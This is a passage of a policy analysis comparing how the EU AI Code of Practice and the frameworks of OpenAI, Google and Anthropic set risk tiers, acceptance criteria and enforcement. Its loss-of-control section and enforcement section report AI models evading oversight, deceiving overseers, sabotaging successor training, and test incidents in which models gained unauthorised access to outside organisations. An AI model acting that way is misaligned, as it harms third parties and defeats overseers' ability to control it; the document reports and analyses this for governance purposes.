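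Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber offence, yet the company restricts its models' hacking abilities quite heavily. Besides the safeguards on Fable 5, it has a programme that lets security professionals apply for access to restricted abilities on some models. It also gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could find flaws in important software. The voluntary policy alone gives a poor picture of how seriously Anthropic takes this risk. The tiers that correspond to these restrictions belong in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

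### Loss of control

The tiers for loss of control cover two dangers. A model could escape or deceive the people in charge of it, or it could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer keep up with what it produces. All three companies deal with the first, and Google and Anthropic set explicit tiers for the second.

OpenAI's three tiers combine general skill with the ability to avoid detection. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by people who read its written reasoning. The two abilities may not develop together, and it is unclear where OpenAI would put a model with Tier 3 skills and Tier 1 deceptiveness. A very capable model that hides nothing is much less worrying than one that can insert flaws into software without expert reviewers noticing.

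OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the tier descriptions mentions self-improvement or AI research. The company's definition of the category also differs slightly from the Code's, adding autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Computer intrusion is not on that list, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have to count either as a model evading its developer's controls or as a cyber risk.

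Google added its lower level for loss of control in April 2026. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This wording is cautious, because doubt about the model counts towards reaching the level, but it is also vague. The GovAI commentary calls this level arguably the most important of the new ones to get right and complains that Google doesn't name the tests it would use. Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from its own staff's use of the model. It may then add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning during risky internal work.

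Anthropic's corresponding threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. Anthropic expects systems to meet this threshold first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk to be low but noted that general release had created new ways for harm to occur.

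### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Google has two critical levels for AI research. At the first, people have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. At the second, the model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, for about the same cost. Google recommends SL3 for the first level and SL4 for the second. It says someone who stole a model at the second level could quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in its other critical levels.

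Anthropic also has two routes to its AI research threshold, and it gives numbers for both. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.
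- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. To meet the threshold, they would have to achieve two years of such improvement, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the effort doesn't always produce twice the progress. According to Anthropic, the February 2026 version of the policy allowed these two meanings to be confused, and the company clarified it in April.

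Also in February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier and lower threshold for AI research. It admitted that crossing that threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. On 10 November 2026, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the new threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

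METR had published an assessment of the same question five days earlier, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

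This strongly supports the view that Anthropic has met its threshold, and it suggests that the company could have relied partly on observation. METR's estimate of the speed-up matches the required doubling, and its explanation matches the requirement about automation. But what METR measured differs from what the policy requires in two ways. METR measured well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. These are only part of overall capability, and progress may be slower on messier work, which weakens the case for an observed doubling. The comparison period may also differ. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2024 and 2025, the speed-up over research without AI would be even greater than METR's figure, which would strengthen the case.

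Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since the threshold is about the danger of faster AI development, but it means the public has to rely on METR's word for the most important part of the assessment.

Under Anthropic's policy, expectation is enough to meet the threshold, which is good because it gives earlier warning. Google's first AI research level applies only once someone has used the model to speed up progress, and by then the company may have little chance to prepare. However, a company can more easily dispute a threshold based on expectation, since it can always say that it expects less.

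Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep detailed logs of all important internal AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular assessments of how its models behave. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They include security at roughly SL4 and a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

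Anthropic must get a full outside review of any risk report that covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. But when Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold, it relied partly on models it has yet to build, so it is not obvious that any existing model is highly capable in this sense. Anthropic should say which of its models, if any, it now considers highly capable.

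### Harmful manipulation

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had no tier for manipulation in their safety policies when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, but *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, April 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The third draft of the Code, published a month before that change, already required signatories to assess manipulation.

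Google was the first of the three to add a level, in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new tests for the level, some with human participants. The timing, two months after the Code, suggests the Code had some influence, though Google may have had other reasons.

Google's level has three conditions. The model must be able to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially", it must do so in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and the result must be additional expected harm at severe scale. Experiments with participants can measure the first condition, but Google doesn't say how large a change is substantial. The experiments by Velez and by Hackenburg and their colleagues suggest that the answer could depend on whether the persuasion is open or covert and how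 long afterwards Google measures the change.

The last condition is even harder to measure, because it depends on how many people a manipulator reaches and what those people do as a result. Google calls both the level and its assessment of the risk exploratory, and the tier is not yet measurable.

Anthropic's position on manipulation is less clear. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. In its July 2026 overview, it included harmful manipulation among the risks the same framework covers. Anthropic may have added the category in between, perhaps because SB 53 was the immediate reason for the first version, or it may have left manipulation out of the announcement. Its voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

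OpenAI has dealt with the conflict between its 2025 decision and the Code by listing manipulation as one of four systemic risks in its compliance document. Its definition is narrower than the Code's, which covers distortion of beliefs as well as human behaviour and mentions high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI's definition covers only behaviour and doesn't mention those decision-makers. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

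OpenAI's section on manipulation says that "this risk tier is subject to further research", but it doesn't describe a tier. OpenAI says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, and that it is at an early stage of developing an approach to manipulation. The Code requires both a tier and an estimate for all four risks.

OpenAI argues that many of these risks are best addressed at the level of the whole system, for instance by monitoring how people use a model after release, rather than by testing it beforehand. Such monitoring can catch an influence operation while it is under way, but it can't help a provider decide whether to release the model, which is what the Code's tiers are for. Google's experiments with participants show that some testing before release is possible. OpenAI could also use what it has learned from monitoring its earlier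 models to write a provisional tier, and revise it as the evidence improves.

On the public evidence, OpenAI has reconciled its position with the Code's list of risks but not with the requirement to write tiers. Its full Framework may contain a manipulation tier that the summary leaves out. If it doesn't, the AI Office has a fairly straightforward case that OpenAI is not following Measure 4.1.

### Whether the levels correspond across categories

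OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not explain how levels of one risk correspond to levels of another. OpenAI numbers its tiers from 1 to 3 in three categories, but it does not say that a Tier 2 cyber risk is as serious as a Tier 2 CBRN risk. Google comes closest to a common measure, because its critical levels for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation all refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale". However, Google does not explain how it judges severity for such different harms, so the phrase does not make the levels comparable.

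The companies don't write much about overall systemic risk either. OpenAI reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but it describes no step for considering the categories together. Its "holistic judgment" is about whether a model has reached a particular threshold.

Google also assesses its levels one at a time. If a model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable, even if the model is just below several. Google describes AI research ability as a factor that could increase several other risks, but doesn't include this in an overall judgement. The GovAI commentary suggests that Google should explain how it will assess the overall risk from its models, and cites Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

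Anthropic's policy commits the company to an overall judgement of risk in each risk report. The full entry reads, "We will provide an overall risk assessment." The next entry requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy gives no method for combining a risk of sabotage with a risk of biological weapons.

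## Who sets the acceptable level and who checks it

Each provider chooses its own level of acceptable risk and justifies it in its Framework. The AI Office can question that justification, but it doesn't approve the level or the model before release.

Under Measure 1.1, the provider must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed and, if so, by what process. It may answer that they do not.

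### The arguments for and against provider discretion

One argument for this arrangement is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good common limit. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in a recital that finding the best ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". Even Martino Lena (2026), a critic of the present system, says in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast.

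Unsettled science is a good reason to let providers work out which test results show that a model is dangerous, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger the public should bear. A regulator could, for instance, set a maximum yearly probability for an attack that kills more than a thousand people and leave each provider to translate that into test scores. This limit would be hard to enforce, because risk estimates are still so rough that a provider could probably find reasonable-looking assumptions that put its model just under it.

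The other argument, made by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, is that criteria set in advance stop providers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The temptation to adjust it is greatest then, because the company has already paid for the training and its competitors may be about to release their own models.

The Code only partly prevents providers from changing the acceptable level of risk after seeing test results. A provider must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk. If it notifies the Commission during training, this deadline may fall well before the final tests. But the provider can still raise a tier once it has the results, as long as it records the change and shows the AI Office the new version. CSET is therefore too confident in saying that providers "cannot" change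 the level.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against a set of criteria and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. The median provider scored 17% on risk analysis and evaluation. The best scores in the industry came to only 39% in that area, compared with 75% on risk governance. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that people are still developing. This supports the argument about unsettled science, but it also means companies are setting limits with methods they have not yet mastered.

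The main objection is that the regulated company sets its own limit. CSET raised this objection, warning that commercial interests could get in the way of caution. Even an honest company is likely to accept more risk than the public would, because it bears most of the cost of delaying a model, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised a related concern in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. Joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification would catch a provider that misreports a score, but not one that reports its score honestly and compares it with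 a limit that is far too high.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

The table shows the main deadlines in the Code, whose text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

| What the provider sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework, and each update | Within 5 business days of finalising it |
| Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
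| Updated Model Report | Within 5 business days of finalising it; at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report on a serious incident | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
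| Later reports on the incident | At least every four weeks until the provider has resolved it, and a final report within 60 days after that |

The Framework must be unredacted. In the Model Report, a provider may redact only what national security law requires it to.

Under these deadlines, the AI Office mostly checks a provider's decision after the model is out. A provider can use the extra 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify accepting the risks and give details of the safety margins, but it need not include the test results. For three weeks, the AI Office might therefore have the provider's argument without most of the evidence, while people are already using the model.

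The AI Office can also ask for records that are not in either document. Under Measure 10.1, a provider must record the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing particular methods. If a provider raised a tier shortly before a release, these records could show whether it had a technical reason or wanted the model to pass.

Commitment 8 adds a check inside the company by requiring a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how the company handles it, and giving assurance that the whole process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of these duties and a checklist for providers. A large provider can comply partly by having an executive who monitors risk management but does not also run research or product development. Separating the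 roles makes it easier for someone to object to a release, although everyone involved still works for a company that wants to sell the model.

### Outside evaluators

A provider may skip independent testing before release only if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if an early search found no qualified testers. The provider must justify the decision in its Model Report.

To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and the provider must not control its conclusions. An organisation that gets most of its income from one AI company would clearly fail, but it is harder to judge one that gets a tenth of its budget from a single contract.

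The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants' suggestions included changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. If the AI Office sets the standard very high, fewer evaluators will qualify, and providers could find it easier to say that they couldn't find one.

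Outside testing continues after release. Under Measure 3.5, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, the model's written reasoning. A model that is similarly safe to one already assessed is exempt. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

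Some companies already worked with outside evaluators before the Commission could enforce any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes Anthropic giving the UK AI Security Institute an early version of a model, and cites the company's statement that its settings for outside evaluations prevent it from storing the content. Such access can change from one model to the next. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The Code leaves the choice of evaluator to the provider, so this doesn't show a breach.

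Outside evaluators are most useful for checking measurements. In the earlier example, they might find that a model solves 53% of a set of hacking tasks when the provider had reported 38%. But they would still compare that figure with the provider's own 50% threshold. As Martino Lena points out, adding experts doesn't solve this problem if they grade models against standards the providers wrote.

### What the public can see

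Under Measure 10.2, providers publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Providers can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the provider makes the first judgement. CSET criticised these limits for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

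It is sensible for a provider to keep the weaknesses of its filters secret, because publishing them would help people get around the filters. But this is a poor reason to withhold the acceptable level of risk. An attacker learns very little from a statement that a company will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack, and the statement is useful to the people who might suffer from one.

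### Marginal-risk clauses

Some safety frameworks let the provider relax its own requirements if a competitor releases something dangerous. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

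The reasoning is that only the added, or "marginal", risk matters. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may prevent little harm by holding back a similar one. It would also lose customers to a less careful rival, which could leave the world worse off.

The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories at the Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), it stressed that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office therefore appears to accept such clauses in principle, but how often providers could use them depends largely on what it regards as exceptional. Companies release new models every few months, and some competitor will nearly always have weaker safeguards,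 so under a loose reading the exception could apply most of the time.

A marginal-risk clause changes what happens when a model reaches a tier, but not the tier itself. For example, the earlier cyber tier begins at 50% of tasks solved and requires filters on the model's answers. If a provider's new model solves 55% but the filters aren't ready, the provider would normally have to wait or restrict the release. But if a competitor then releases a model that solves 60% and has no filters, the clause could let the provider argue that attackers would use the better model anyway, and release its own without filters. The tier in the Framework would still begin at 50%, but the risk the provider could accept in practice would depend on what its least careful competitor had released.

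A third company with a similar clause could also point to the first two models to justify releasing its own with weak safeguards. If the original competitor later withdrew its model, the remaining two companies could each cite the other's model as the reason for keeping theirs on the market.

The argument about marginal risk also works better for some of the four specified risks than for others. For CBRN and cyber offence, the risk depends largely on how much a model adds to the help that attackers can already get. For manipulation, a second persuasive chatbot may reach people who never used the first, in which case much of the harm is additional. For loss of control, the argument mostly fails, because a competitor's model being hard to control doesn't make the provider's own model safer.

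A provider has little need for a special clause to take competitors into account, because it can already use market analyses of other models in its risk estimate. If a competitor's release reduces the risk that the provider's model adds, the estimate will fall, and the AI Office can check the reasoning. A clause that directly relaxes the safeguards lets the provider skip this analysis. Such a clause is also hard to reconcile with the provider's duty to justify how its acceptance criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, since a risk doesn't become acceptable when another company takes a bigger one.

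If providers keep these clauses, they should at least list the safeguards they will never drop, tell the AI Office before using one, and set a date for the normal requirements to return.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

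Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

To use these powers well, the AI Office needs people who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act overall. They warned that the EU would lose specialists to the UK AI Security Institute if it kept to its usual hiring procedures, because the institute recruits faster and pays far more than is normal in government. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office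 was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for companies that build on the models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel, which the chairs had recommended, could matter a lot for acceptance criteria, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell the AI Office that managers moved a tier to fit a test result.

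The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they went to some developers of the most advanced models, which Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen did not name. She said the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models
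- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to respond.

Another round of requests followed the Hugging Face intrusion and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office first reviewed documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. By late November, the Commission was also asking how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted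 information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Any such case will be legally difficult, because the AI Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Office could also use Measure 7.6 of the Code, which gives a serious incident or near miss involving a model "or a similar model" as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. So even if the test was exempt, a provider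 may have to reconsider whether the risks from a similar model already on the market are still acceptable.

The November question about changes to risk assessments is the closest the Commission has publicly come to challenging a provider's acceptance criteria. In the reported questions, the Commission does not ask any company to defend where it set a tier. The August requests to providers of models with systemic risk included extra questions about their Article 55 duties, some of which may have covered this. Still, the Commission's known priorities have been security, outside testing, monitoring and incidents. These are sensible places to start because it is easier to establish that a model broke into another company's systems than that a tier should have begun at 40% instead of 50%.

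### Who should define acceptable risk

Martino Lena's main criticism, published on 2 November 2026, is that the AI Office enforces using definitions "it has little power over". Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They often present these decisions as technical, although they also involve value judgements.

Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused to attempt a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI took the cautious approach and counted refusals as successes. If a model solves 42 tasks out of 100, fails 46 and refuses 12, its score is 54% with refusals counted as successes, 42% with refusals counted as failures, and about 48% with refusals left out. It would reach a tier that begins at 50% only under the first method. Another provider could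 count refusals differently and still describe its tier in the same words.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where providers have to make such judgements. Providers would record what they decided at each point and why, but would still be free to make their own decisions. The AI Office could then see which providers regularly make unusual choices and ask them for reasons.

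A shared list of providers' scoring choices would be a useful addition to the Code because it would make those choices easier to compare. Providers must already explain in their Model Reports how they scored their tests, so the AI Office should be able to find out how each one treats refusals. But it would have to search through long reports that follow no common format, and the public can't search them at all. The list wouldn't give the AI Office grounds to reject a choice that a provider has explained clearly but that accepts too much risk.

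Later that month, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, beginning with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

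The committee was writing about the UK, which has no law on the safety of the most advanced models. The EU has filled several of the other gaps on the committee's list, including legal powers to gain access to models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a release. The first gap remains because, although the AI Office can order a model off the market, neither the Act nor the Code contains a publicly agreed level of risk at which it should do so.

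## Whether the Code makes the four risks comparable

Even without an agreed level of acceptable risk, a provider could at least be equally strict about all four specified risks. To check that, someone would have to compare a level of one risk with a level of another. It helps to keep this apart from two easier comparisons:

- **One risk across models.** Is a provider's new model more dangerous than its last one when it comes to biological weapons?
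- **One risk across companies.** Is a model in OpenAI's Tier 2 for cyber offence about as dangerous as one at Google's critical level?
- **Different risks within one model.** Is the model's cyber risk greater than its CBRN risk?

The Code has detailed rules only for comparing models.

### Comparing models

Under Appendix 2, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, the safe reference model, and skip some of the work. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error. And the provider must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

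Suppose a new model solves 30% of a set of biology tasks and 45% of a set of hacking tasks, while the reference model solves 34% and 38%. If the new model meets the other conditions, it counts as similarly safe for CBRN, and the provider can skip outside testing for that risk. Outside evaluators still have to test it for cyber offence, unless the provider can show that the higher hacking score makes no material difference to the risk.

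This procedure can establish that a model is no more dangerous than its reference model, but not how dangerous either is. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. The provider only has to know the reference model well enough and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A provider probably can't build a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than the last and becomes the reference for the next. Newer reference models must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 seems to exclude models that used the exemptions. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

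None of this helps to compare different risks. A provider can know that two models are equally safe for CBRN and equally safe for cyber offence without knowing which of the two risks is greater.

### Comparing companies

The reference model may come from another company if the signatory has enough insight into it. The Code assumes the signatory has enough insight if it has everything it would need to fully assess the model, including the model's parameters. Competitors rarely share that much, so the reference will usually be one of the signatory's own models.

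Commitment 6 contains a looser comparison. It exempts a provider from the Code's security requirements for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The commitment refers to capabilities in general, without separating the risks, so it doesn't specify whether the exemption would apply to a model that is weaker than the downloadable one at most things but better at virology.

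Neither rule aligns companies' tiers. The drafters dropped their plan for a comparable scale across signatories, and the same chemical-weapons ability can reach OpenAI's Tier 2 without reaching Anthropic's first threshold. If two providers use the same test, the AI Office can compare their scores, but it would have to work out for itself what the same score means under each provider's tiers. The European Commission says the purpose of the Signatory Taskforce is coherent application of the Code, so signatories could reasonably use its meetings to agree on matching tiers.

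The Code sets one standard that means roughly the same thing for every provider. Each provider's security must protect against "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code has no similar description for any tier of the four risks.

### Probability and severity as common ground

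The AI Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm is the obvious starting point for comparing different risks within one model. Every provider has to estimate both for every risk. If it estimated them the same way each time, it could compare the results.

The Act's definition of risk doesn't guarantee that the four risks are comparable. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find that the definition's terms "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things. They write mainly about how the Act classifies AI systems, but the Code relies on the same definition.

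A probability depends on how the provider defines the event. If a chatbot gives decisive help with a serious cyberattack in one of every 10 billion conversations, and people have 2 billion independent conversations with it a year, there is about an 18% chance that this happens at least once during the year. A provider that estimates one risk per conversation and another per year has to convert one of the figures before it can compare them.

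Harms that have never happened are even harder to assess. Gasiola and colleagues note that one school of statistics may give such a harm a probability of zero, while another starts from a prior estimate and arrives at a positive figure. The choice between them could determine the result for loss of control, but it makes little difference for ordinary cyberattacks, which happen all the time.

Severity has no agreed unit, since money suits some harms much better than others. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission considered it impossible to quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes award money for such harms, however. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad.

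Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity where money is an unsuitable measure. A ranking lets a provider call one harm worse than another without deciding how much worse. However, the provider can't sensibly multiply these ranks by probability, because the gap between ranks 1 and 2 may be much smaller than the gap between ranks 2 and 3.

### Shared characteristics and proportionality

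Appendix 1.2 gives providers a common set of characteristics for describing risks, such as how quickly a harm occurs and whether it can be reversed. An engineered pandemic would be very hard to reverse, and a few people could start it. A cyberattack may spread faster, but the damage may be easier to repair. The harm from manipulation depends heavily on how many people use the model. The appendix doesn't weight these characteristics, so they don't show which risk is greatest.

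Recital (c), the Code's proportionality principle, makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risks, but it doesn't require providers to compare one risk with another. A provider that spends twice as much effort on cyber offence as on manipulation presumably thinks the cyber risk is greater. But a provider can also follow the recital one risk at a time, for instance by testing for cyber offence more thoroughly as its models get better at hacking.

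### The Security Goal

The rules on model theft come closer to forcing a comparison of the four risks. A thief who copies a model gets all its abilities at once, so a provider can't protect the model's knowledge of biology without also protecting its hacking skills. Measure 6.1 requires the provider to set a single Security Goal that specifies which kinds of attackers its defences must stop, taking into account what its models can do.

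If a provider's CBRN tier calls for RAND's security level SL3 and its cyber tier calls for SL4, a model that has reached both tiers needs SL4. The provider has then placed the two tiers on a common scale, at least for how much protection they need.

That scale doesn't measure danger very well, because the level of protection also depends on how the provider weighs security against other goals. Google recommends SL2+ for its critical levels of CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation, but this doesn't necessarily mean it considers the three equally dangerous, because its reasons for not going higher on cyber offence include the harm to innovation.

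Theft also matters more for some risks than for others. A model that deceives its own developers is dangerous even if nobody steals it. The security requirements end once a provider lets anyone download the model, although all four risks remain and some may grow.

### The incident deadlines

Measure 9.3 orders different kinds of harm by reporting deadline: two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. METR's template describes these timelines as "based on incident severity", but that would make a cybersecurity breach that hurt nobody more severe than a death.

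The order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency. After a break-in, the attacker may still be inside the network or may be using the same method on other companies, so an early report could help the authorities limit the damage. After a death, they can often do less right away, and it may take longer to find out whether the model played any part. The word "irreversible" in the two-day category fits this explanation less well, but a quick warning about one power station could still protect the others.

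Severity has some influence on the deadlines, since deaths must be reported sooner than injuries. But one death and 10,000 deaths have the same ten-day limit. Elsewhere in Commitment 9, the Code also requires the detail in an incident report and the resources a provider devotes to the incident to be appropriate to its severity.

The reporting deadlines don't match the four risks. A chemical attack could fall under the ten-day limit if it killed people, or under the two-day limit if it permanently disabled a water supply. A model that copies its own parameters out of storage falls under the five-day limit. A manipulation campaign has no category of its own, so the provider would normally have to report it only if it broke a law protecting fundamental rights or seriously damaged someone's health.

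### What is missing

In its Framework, a provider does use the same unit for all four risks when it estimates how long its models will take to pass the highest tier reached so far. For example, it might expect to pass its next cyber tier in six months and its next CBRN tier in two years. These estimates help the provider decide which safeguards to build first, but the risk that reaches its next tier first may not be the most severe.

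To compare the dangers themselves, a provider would need fixed definitions of severity levels, such as a rule that "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths. The Code has none, so a "critical" cyber risk and a "critical" CBRN risk may differ greatly in severity. It also doesn't require providers to convert deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy into a common unit.

The Code also doesn't require the same tier number to mean the same level of danger for different risks. The glossary says a tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk", but Measure 4.1 lets providers define the tiers for each risk separately, so a provider could have two tiers for cyber offence and five for CBRN. A provider also has to add a new tier whenever a model reaches the top one, so a Tier 4 for cyber offence may simply mean that the provider's models have already reached three earlier tiers.

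### An example with three estimates

Suppose a provider's Model Report contains the following estimates, leaving loss of control aside. The Code allows all three formats.

| Risk | Estimate | Expected loss per year | Rank by expected loss | Rank by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0.1% a year, €500 billion of damage | €0.5 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Cyber offence | 10% a year, €2 billion of damage | €0.2 billion | 2 | 1 |
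| Harmful manipulation | "Moderate" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The expected loss (probability multiplied by damage) from CBRN is two and a half times that from cyber offence, but cyber offence is a hundred times as likely. A provider could therefore use the same figures to rank either risk as more serious, and Measure 3.4 doesn't specify whether to rank by expected loss or by probability.

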